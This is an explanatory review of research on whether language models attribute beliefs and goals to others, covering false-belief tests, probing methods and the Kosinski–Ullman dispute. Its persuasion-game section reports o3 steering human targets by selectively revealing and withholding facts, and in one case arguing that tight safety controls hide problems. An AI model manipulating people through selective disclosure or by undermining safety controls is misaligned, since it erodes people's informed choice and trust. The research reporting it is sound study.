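# How AI models represent and attribute beliefs and goals to other agents

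## What does it mean for a neural network to represent someone else's belief or goal?

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple numerical units. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. These systems process material that involves many agents, such as characters in stories, users who type questions, and other players in a game. What an agent does next depends on what it believes and wants, so a network that predicts behaviour well may contain information about those beliefs and wants in its internal numbers. Researchers in machine learning, psychology, philosophy and neuroscience study whether networks contain this information, in what form, and whether it affects their outputs.

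Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from those mental states. The term comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses definitions of these mental states from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief is an agent's estimate of which of many possible states the world is in, for example a probability for each. A desire is a ranking or weighting of possible future states. An intention is a plan, formed from beliefs and desires, to behave in a way that leads to a wanted state. A woman who wants her umbrella and believes it is in the hall will intend to go to the hall, and will go there even if someone has taken the umbrella to the car. "Goal" is a looser word for a wanted state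 that an agent is acting to reach.

### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic test of belief attribution in 1983. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer (retold in Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001, *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*). The child who hears the story has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 for use with autistic children, and Bloom and German (2000) call this version the standard one. In it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

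The test depends on Sally being out of the room when Anne moves the marble. If Sally had stayed and watched, she would believe that the marble is in the box, where it really is. A child who ignored Sally's mind and simply named the marble's location would then answer correctly, and nobody could tell that child from one who had worked out what Sally thinks. The same problem arises with any question about a true belief. Because Sally doesn't see the move, she still believes that the marble is in the basket, so the first child answers "the box" and the second answers "the basket". Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the marble really? where did Sally put it?) to catch children who have lost track of the story.

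In Wimmer and Perner's study, none of the 3-to-4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4-to-6-year-olds and 86% of the 6-to-9-year-olds, according to the abstract that PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces. Forgetting explains little of this, since the 4-to-6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of cases. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found the same improvement with age, from below chance to above it, across countries and versions of the task. Young children score below the 50% expected from guessing between two places because they keep naming the real location, as one would expect from a machine that tracked facts and had no separate record of beliefs.

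Wimmer and Perner then continued their stories so that the mistaken character wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Children who had understood his false belief correctly predicted 85% of the time that he would send a rival to where the object really was, or a friend to where it was not. Making that prediction requires considering both his belief and his intention.

The false-belief task distinguishes attributing a belief to someone from knowing the facts, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. The story mentions the basket first, so a model could also get the right answer by choosing the first location mentioned.

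### What the model takes to be true, what it attributes, and what it outputs

Suppose a language model reads the story and has to continue the sentence "Sally will look for her marble in the". The model may carry information that the marble is in the box. It may also carry information that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Assigning a belief to another agent in this way is called "belief attribution". The word the model outputs doesn't directly show whether it has made this attribution, although people often treat it as if it does. The model could output "basket" because its training text contained many copies of this story. It could also output "box" despite carrying information about Sally's belief, if some other part of the computation outweighed that information.

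The TruthfulQA test shows how far a model's output can differ from the information available to it. The test uses questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that a model truthfully answered roughly 38% of the questions after an ordinary preface, 58% after a preface that presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, and fewer than 20% after a preface full of conspiracy theories. None of the prefaces contained any facts about the questions, but they changed whose answers the model was in effect predicting.

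Researchers disagree on whether a language model itself takes anything to be true. Andreas doubts it, because he thinks a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs of its own, only those of whichever agent it is simulating at the time. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take seriously the possibility that models track truth, since doing so would help them predict text. Researchers can study attribution without settling this dispute, as long as they can find some difference between how the model internally represents "the marble is in the box" and "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket".

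### Looking inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each layer adds its results to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes an input. They change with every text, whereas the weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

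Information can move only from earlier words to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position of the last layer. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "New Orleans is in", the information that makes "Louisiana" likely must reach the vector at "in" by the last layer. Similarly, the information that makes "basket" likely must move from the story to the last word of the question about Sally, and researchers can investigate at which word and layer it arrives.

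They have four main tools for this.

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "Sally believes basket", from activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein liken probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.
- Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations during processing and watching how the output changes.
- An interchange intervention, or activation patching, runs the network on two matched inputs and replaces some activations in one run with those from the other. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, for example, ask a model about a character who does not appear in its story, so that the answer is "unknown", and then paste in activations from a run on a story that does include the character, to see whether the answer turns into "beer".
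- Ablation disables chosen units or parameters and records which abilities suffer.

A probe only reads. The other methods change the computation, and so they can provide evidence about what the network uses.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

A philosophical tradition starts from the idea of carrying information. Smoke carries information about fire and thermometers carry information about temperature, in the examples of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), and a successful probe shows that activations carry information in a similar sense. Taken alone this is a low bar, for a mathematical reason. Let S be a sentence, T some property of it and R the vectors that a network computes from S. Because the network computes R from S and nothing else, R cannot hold more information about T than S does:

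I(R; T) ≤ I(S; T)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If different sentences always get different vectors, the two sides are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) draws the conclusion that a network's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The same reasoning covers Sally. Her story settles what she believes, so any vectors that preserve the story settle it as well, and a powerful enough probe could work out her belief from a network that had never done so. Many researchers therefore keep their probes simple, which leaves the probe little room to solve the task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects such limits, on the ground that the best measure of information comes from the best probe. That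 is right about the quantity of information. Simple probes are after something else, namely whether the network has already put the information into an easily readable form.

Philosophers have also wanted more than information because representations such as beliefs and maps can be wrong, whereas smoke, which carries information about fire, cannot. Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) therefore sets three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, it could in principle misrepresent the property, and the network uses it to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the second condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so do not belong in a diagnostic list. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant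 for their purposes, since a state that marks claims as true or false can always mark one wrongly.

When a network represents someone else's belief, the belief itself can be false, or the network can be wrong about what the person believes. Suppose the marble is in the box, but Sally believes it is somewhere else. The network is correct if it assigns her that false belief, and it makes an error if it assigns her the belief that the marble is in the box. An experimenter who scores a probe against the marble's actual location will count the correct attribution as a failure.

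The requirement that a model use a representation does the most to rule out accidental patterns. This is easy to test for grammar. After the word "People", a model should favour "are" over "is", and if an experimenter edits the internal code for "People" from plural to singular, the preference should reverse. Use is harder to test for beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, because a belief leads to no particular output without a goal. For example, a model aiming to inform and a model aiming to deceive would both do better with more accurate beliefs, but they would write opposite things.

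### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a model's internal state belief-like. (Prakash and colleagues mistakenly credit the list to Bortoletto and colleagues.) A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the standards for a model's own beliefs about the world, so each needs some adjustment before it fits a belief that the model attributes to someone else.

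**Accuracy.** Beliefs decoded from a model should be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. Beliefs decoded for Sally should match what she would believe given what she has seen. High accuracy on a test set can be misleading. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements well, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Even a probe that handles negation might be detecting another property that correlates with truth in the test set, such as "most Westerners believe this". That property is itself an attributed belief, so a probe built to find what a model represents as true could instead find what the model represents people as believing.

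The decoded beliefs should be **coherent**, meaning that they fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the decoder finds strong belief in "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should find the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should also work on compound sentences. A decoder for Sally's beliefs should not find that she believes both that the marble is in the basket and that the basket is empty. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the truth. For example, they don't need to know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even to know that it is either even or odd. Burns and colleagues built a probing method around this idea, but Herrmann and Levinstein found it fragile, because other properties of sentences, such as "true in some imagined world" and "believed by most Westerners", are also roughly coherent.

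Under the uniformity standard, the same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. For attributed beliefs, it would have to work across characters, objects and plots. The evidence on truth is mildly unfavourable. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is pragmatic. A model could track truth in different ways in different cases, so that no single probe could detect it. The model would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

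**Use.** The model should rely on the state in the way a belief would require. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If an experimenter shifts its internal code for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The matching experiment for Sally would alter the code for her belief and check that the model's prediction of where she looks changes but its answer to "where is the marble really?" does not.

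### Dennett's alternative

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether a system has beliefs depends on its patterns of behaviour, with no conditions on what happens inside it. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes a strategy of prediction: attribute beliefs and desires to a system, work out what it would be rational to do given those states, and expect the system to do it. Any system that this strategy predicts and explains is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". One can say that a thermostat, the usual test case, closed the switch because it perceived a temperature below 65 degrees, wanted 65 and thought that closing the switch would get it there. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a condition. Talk of belief and desire has to show what different episodes of behaviour have in common, where a mechanical description is unlikely to do so. For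 example, an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and "it wants food" identifies what those episodes share.

On Dennett's view, a neural network attributes beliefs to others if treating it as something that does so predicts its answers across many kinds of stories. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that people understood each other this way for a very long time with almost no access to brains, but they give practical reasons for looking inside a model. Economists can get people to reveal their beliefs by paying for forecasts. Someone who states a probability x earns 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not. The expected payment is highest when x equals the person's real confidence, which gives them a reason to report it honestly. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann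 and Levinstein also wrote in 2024 that models produce little behaviour beyond text and do no long-term planning, though this is less accurate for a model operating software through a long task. However, experimenters can read and alter every number in a network, which no one can do with a person.

The choice between the two views matters when two networks give the same answers on every story tried so far, but one keeps track of beliefs and the other matches phrases. On Dennett's account, there is no basis for distinguishing them until they answer a new story differently. Evidence from inside the networks might reveal the difference sooner and suggest which new story to try.

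### Why training on text could produce such representations

Language models train on text in which nobody has labeled the characters' beliefs. Some critics, including Murray Shanahan, have argued that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

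Andreas explains how the same could happen with beliefs and goals. He describes writing as a chain of steps. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, which together lead to an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to the text U:

(B, D) → I → U

A language model is given only the text, but the writer's beliefs and desires affect the whole document, so a model that can infer them from the opening will predict the rest better. For example, a writer who promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual opinions, and a good predictor should use that.

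To test the idea, Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each from three types of author: A-types, who believed one set of propositions; B-types, who believed another; and O-types, who believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He then trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on the documents without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author type of new documents with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type documents, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had encoded the author type, and this encoding controlled its output. The inference was about as easy as it could be, though, because there were only three author types and the documents were lists of bare facts.

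Two experiments with natural language support the same conclusion. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without star ratings, and found one unit whose activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. Li and colleagues probed transformers that had processed text adventures and laboratory protocols, and decoded the states of objects with up to 97% accuracy, including states that the text implied without mentioning. After they edited the representation of a beaker from full to empty, the models never generated instructions to pour it out. Andreas counts this as evidence about belief. It is weaker evidence about attribution, because no one in the texts is wrong about the beaker, so a representation of the facts would look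 the same as a representation of somebody's belief.

Sally's story adds a layer to Andreas's argument. Its writer knows where the marble is but still sends Sally to the basket, so a model has to predict a writer who is predicting Sally. Andreas does extend his claim to agents mentioned in a text. In his example, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, read about a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber. When the text called the observer, Pat, a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the text said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. Here the model's account of the facts differs from its account of Pat's belief. But this was a single sample, and Andreas describes the representations found so far as narrow slices, useful for specific tasks. Tracking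 what characters believe can help a model predict text, but training on text equally favors any simpler rule that predicts the words as well.

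## What can a model's answers show about whether it attributes beliefs?

A model can name the basket without attributing any belief to Sally, so researchers write variants of the story in which belief attribution and a simpler rule lead to different answers. Each variant can exclude only the rules its designer thought of.

### What each control rules out

Besides stories like Sally's, researchers often use a false-belief task called "unexpected contents", in which a container has a misleading label. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) describes a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then continues two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of; this checks whether the model has followed the story. In the second,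 Sam calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something, and the right word is "chocolate".

A model might choose "chocolate" because people are more likely to phone a friend about chocolate than about popcorn. Kosinski therefore repeated each story with the two foods swapped. True-belief versions can detect rules that swapping misses, such as "repeat the label" or "assume the character is wrong", which still produce the right word after the swap. In one version, Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label. In another, the label is correct. In a third, a cousin phones to tell her that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her cousin. The right answer is "popcorn" in all three, so a model that always assumes a mistake fails them all, and a model that always repeats the label fails the first and the third. In the matching controls for stories like Sally's, the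 character watches the move or hears about it, or the object ends up back where it started.

Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model got both sentences right in all eight versions: the original, its three true-belief controls, and the swapped form of each. A model guessing between two words would get all 16 answers right about once in 65,000 attempts.

Testing models on new stories reduces the risk that they have memorized the answers. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote Kosinski's 40 stories in August 2021, and the models Kosinski tested had trained on data from before September 2021. The models are therefore unlikely to have copied the endings, but they could still have learned the general plot from the many published stories that share it. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025)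 call for tests whose whole pattern differs from that of published tests, since changing the characters and objects leaves the pattern intact.

Wrong answers also need controls, so *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with true-belief stories. If a model fails those, it may not have understood the story, and its failure on a false-belief version is weak evidence about theory of mind.

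### The dispute between Kosinski and Ullman

The first version of the study, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), had no true-belief controls. In it, OpenAI's original GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared with the performance of children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version solved 70%, which he compared with the performance of six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of training on language.

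Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and changed details so that the character should no longer be wrong. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When the bag was made of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as Sam's belief about what was inside. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. A model would make this mistake if it had learned from many Sally-Anne stories to answer that people will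 look in the wrong place.

Some of these alterations are ambiguous. In one, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him, but the story still ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful reader could be unsure where John thinks the cat is. The results also depended on small details of the prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favored popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%, when completing a sentence about which food Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported the opposite result for that sentence, and he traced the difference to an extra space in his original prompt. This weakens the individual finding but supports his broader complaint, since an answer based on a reliable record of Sam's belief should not change because of a space.

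Ullman also argued that a few such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should give it 99% for multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the method. Kosinski replied that Ullman's changes to only two of the 40 tasks cannot show how often models fail, and that a model might fail the transparent bag task because it doesn't understand transparency. The two were partly answering different questions, since Kosinski wanted to know how often a model succeeds and Ullman wanted to know what procedure it follows.

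Kosinski then revised his stories and added the true-belief controls, and PNAS published the study in 2024. The November 2022 version of GPT-3, which Ullman had tested, originally solved 90% of the tasks. It solved 60% after the revisions and 20% once it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4, from June 2023, fell only from 95% to 75%. Scores drop partly because a model that must answer more questions correctly has more chances to fail. But GPT-3's fall from 60% to 20% also means that it often passed a false-belief story but failed the matching true-belief story or a swapped version of it, much as Ullman had said. His objection applies less well to GPT-4, which solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the tasks like Sally's.

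Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75% with the average for six-year-olds in Wellman and colleagues' pooled studies. This comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, since researchers usually score children less strictly. But Kosinski's controls are easier than Ullman's in one respect, because Kosinski states that Sam looks inside, whereas with Ullman's transparent bag the model has to infer that she can see the popcorn.

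Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested that step by changing the transparent-container story in small steps. Their results suggest that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. This supports Kosinski's suggestion that transparency was the problem, but the failure is still partly one of theory of mind, which includes knowing that people form beliefs from what they see. Ullman points out that young children already understand when someone can see into a container.

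### What happened when people took the same tests

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not confuse anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT models again did poorly on the altered stories, but people also failed on half of the alterations. A model's failure on an altered story is therefore weak evidence that it lacks something people have, unless people have passed the same story.

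The check was part of a larger comparison, in which Strachan and colleagues gave five kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model LLaMA2-70B. They tested each model in 15 separate chats and compared the answers with those of 250 people. For every test that was already public, they also wrote new items with the same logic but different content. All the models and nearly all the people got the ordinary false-belief stories right, both old and new. GPT-4 scored higher than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints, and explaining stories that involve things like misdirection.

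GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognizing a faux pas, a remark whose speaker doesn't realize that it will hurt. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. The GPT models recognized that Jill would feel hurt, but they usually answered that it was unclear from the story whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker did know. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, so it could make the inference but had held back from committing to it.

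LLaMA2-70B outperformed people on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one chat. But the expected answer to the key question is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that attributes ignorance to everyone gets full marks. Follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know suggested that LLaMA2-70B had this bias. Scores on the faux pas test can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

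### Newer models and newer tests

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers and found that they mostly concerned false-belief tests and mostly studied GPT models. Even within this narrow range, the results conflict. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites one study in which GPT-4 did better than adults on chains of six nested mental states (what A thinks B wants C to believe, and so on), and another in which models got worse with each added level.

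GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and current ones may not make the same errors. But papers still reported sensitivity to small changes in 2026. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, cite two papers from that year, by Rocca and colleagues and by Rooy, as evidence that models answer slightly modified false-belief stories inconsistently.

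Better scores on the old stories would not settle whether a model attributes beliefs either. Hu and colleagues warn that companies may use published test items to update their models, which could correct the answers without changing the underlying computation. Pang and colleagues suspect that newer models have been explicitly trained on such tasks. They propose using the transparent container to detect this, since a model trained on false-belief stories should attribute false beliefs where there are none. The test is less decisive than they suggest, because people also answer some altered stories incorrectly, and a model could have learned to make the same mistakes from ordinary text.

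### From what someone sees to what they do, and back

Sally's story tests one kind of inference, from what a character has seen to what she will do. BigToM, a dataset that Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests three kinds. The example of John and his cat, which is not from the dataset, can illustrate them.

- **Percept to belief.** John does not see Mark move the cat from the basket to the box. Where does John think the cat is?
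- **Percept to action.** The story is the same, but the question is which container John will open to find the cat.
- **Action back to belief.** The story leaves out whether John saw the move. He comes home wanting the cat and goes straight to the box. Where does he think the cat is?

The backward inference is harder because an action can have several explanations. John's walk to the box is evidence about his belief only if he wants the cat; he might be fetching a sweater. A model has to infer which combination of belief and desire would make the action sensible. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's answers across these inferences followed the same pattern as people's. Moore and colleagues regard the backward questions as better evidence that a model treats beliefs as causes of behavior, although the model is still answering questions about a story it takes no part in.

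Predicting what a character will do is also different from using that prediction to choose one's own actions. Suppose John is about to leave for the vet and asks Mark to help him get ready. A model playing Mark could correctly state that John thinks the cat is in the basket, yet fail to tell him it is in the box. Hu and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track people's beliefs in social situations but had trouble using them to choose suitable actions.

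Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested the same step with remarks that can mean two things. They generated 200 short scenes in Concordia, a simulation framework in which a language model plays each character using that character's own memories. In one group of scenes, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" and the window has a broken handle. If only the listener knows about the handle, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window can be opened despite the handle. The model chose the listener's next action from four options, and Lombardi and Lenci conclude that its choices frequently didn't fit the characters' beliefs. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small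 model, in November 2024. Some of the expected answers also rest on subtle judgments about conversation, so an unexpected choice could reflect a different reading of the remark as easily as a failure to track beliefs.

### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

Moore and colleagues designed a game in which a player has to change another agent's beliefs. A persuader exchanges text messages with a target, who must choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target lacks four of them. Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target would choose C if it learned nothing new and B if it learned all four missing facts. It will choose A only if the persuader reveals a particular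 two of them and withholds the other two.

In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask or infer. Moore and colleagues worked out how often a persuader would win by revealing n facts at random, with repeats allowed:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither of the two harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of revealing both helpful ones given that. The result peaks at about 7.5% with six facts.

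The study compared how well OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from April 2025, and human persuaders persuaded three kinds of target. The first was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, and the third was a person acting on their own values, which a survey had measured beforehand. The table gives the share of games in which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

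| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's mental states, but it easily beat people when those states were shown on the screen. It could evidently work out which facts would change the target's choice once it knew the target's beliefs and values, but it had trouble finding those out. When they were hidden, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times per game and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 times and disclosed 2.5. Disclosing as many facts as o3 did makes it likely that a harmful one is among them.

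o3 persuaded real people far more often, even though it asked the role-players almost nothing in the hidden condition (0.4 questions per game). Moore and colleagues checked what the program would have chosen given the same disclosures. In the hidden games with role-players, it would have gone along with o3 only 2% of the time, and with human persuaders only 2% of the time as well. The human targets were not being foolish. They almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. They volunteered information, and they may have given the persuader the benefit of the doubt when two proposals looked equally good, where the program stuck to its first preference. With targets who held their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about. In one conversation it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

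These results show that o3 could persuade people without first finding out what they believed. The evidence that it outperforms human persuaders is weaker. Its lead in the hidden condition was not statistically significant with either kind of human target. Moore and colleagues also excluded more than half of the games in both experiments, mostly because the target's first choice did not match their values. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games.

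Moore and colleagues interpret the first experiment as showing a difference in kind between people and o3. They think people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behavior, while o3 relies on associations between situations and responses. They acknowledge that weak planning over several turns, limited memory or the program's unnatural way of talking could produce the same scores. People's results also suggest caution, because people failed in most games against the program and did no better when they could see its beliefs and values. The game therefore also requires a good deal of calculation. Like o3, the earlier OpenAI model o1-preview did well in the revealed condition and badly in the hidden one, but models released since April 2025 may not show this pattern.

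### Heuristics in models and in people

Moore and colleagues give "people look for things where they last saw them" as an example of a rule of thumb that solves the false-belief task. The rule predicts that Sally will look in the basket, but it doesn't mention what she believes. According to this argument, if models succeed by using such rules, their success is not theory of mind.

One reply is that people use rules of thumb too. Moore and colleagues' human persuaders asked far fewer questions when their targets were people, and hardly any of what they disclosed would have persuaded the program. Psychologists also disagree about how people attribute mental states. Hu and colleagues list three proposals: that people reason backward from a theory of how minds produce actions, that they imagine making the decision themselves, and that they go directly from visible cues to a mental state. If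 the third is right even some of the time, using cues does not distinguish models from people.

The reply works against the demand that a model reason explicitly about beliefs in every case. It works less well against Ullman's objection that GPT-3.5 kept following the rule after the story had changed so that the rule no longer applied. People can often change their approach when a shortcut stops working. Those playing against the program asked more questions and chose more carefully what to disclose, and some won every game.

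Rules of thumb also differ in how much a model must track about the characters to follow them. A model can follow "repeat the label" without considering Sam. To apply "people look where they last saw it" to new stories, it needs a record of what each character has seen, separate from where things really are. Keeping that record is a large part of attributing a belief about location.

### What behavior alone can establish

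Hu and colleagues separate three claims about what it means for a model to have theory of mind. The weakest is that the model gives the same answers as people. A stronger claim is that it reaches them by the same computation, whatever that computation is. The strongest adds that the computation uses a theory of how mental states produce behavior to infer mental states from behavior. The positive and negative studies can both be right, because most of the positive ones support the first claim and most of the negative ones challenge the second.

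Answers are good evidence for the first claim if people take the same test and the questions cover the situations that matter. That evidence would be enough for Dennett, and may be enough for anyone who only needs to predict what a model will do. Answers can also rule out particular shortcuts, as the true-belief controls did for GPT-3. Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-4's answers about Lisa and the curtains seemed to show an inability until Strachan and colleagues changed the question.

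A model's answers do not show what computation produced them. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. In the mirror test, an animal that touches a mark on its own head counts as recognizing its reflection. The robot would pass this test without recognizing itself. The test can still be informative about animals, because nobody has built that rule into them. Similarly, the false-belief task can be a good test for four-year-olds but a poor one for a model trained on thousands of false-belief stories.

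Even with Kosinski's controls, a model's answers don't show whether it represents beliefs. One rule gives the right word in all eight versions of the popcorn story: name what the label says, unless the character has looked inside or been told what is there, in which case name the real contents. A network might apply this rule by keeping a separate record of what Sam believes, or by detecting phrases such as "looks inside" and "tells her" just before it produces the word. Its answers to those eight versions would be the same either way, but its activations would differ.

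## Can a character's belief be read from a language model's activations?

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes to read a character's belief from a language model's activations rather than its answers. They worked mainly with BigToM stories and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Judging by its answers, this model was poor at attributing false beliefs. Given two options for what a character believed, it chose correctly 95% of the time when the character had seen the key event, but only 33% of the time when the character had missed it. The second score is below the 50% expected from guessing because the model usually chose the option that matched reality.

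### Noor's milk pitcher

In one of the stories, a customer asks Noor, a barista, for a cappuccino with oat milk, and she fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In one ending Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They gave every combination two labels, one for whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view and one for whether it is actually true. They call the second the "oracle" label, after an imagined spectator who knows everything that happens in the story.

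| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True for Noor? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | It contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The model read each story and statement without being asked anything. Zhu and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and trained two separate probes on each head, one for each label. A probe computes

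p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of numbers the head produces, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid turns the weighted sum into a probability p that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels.

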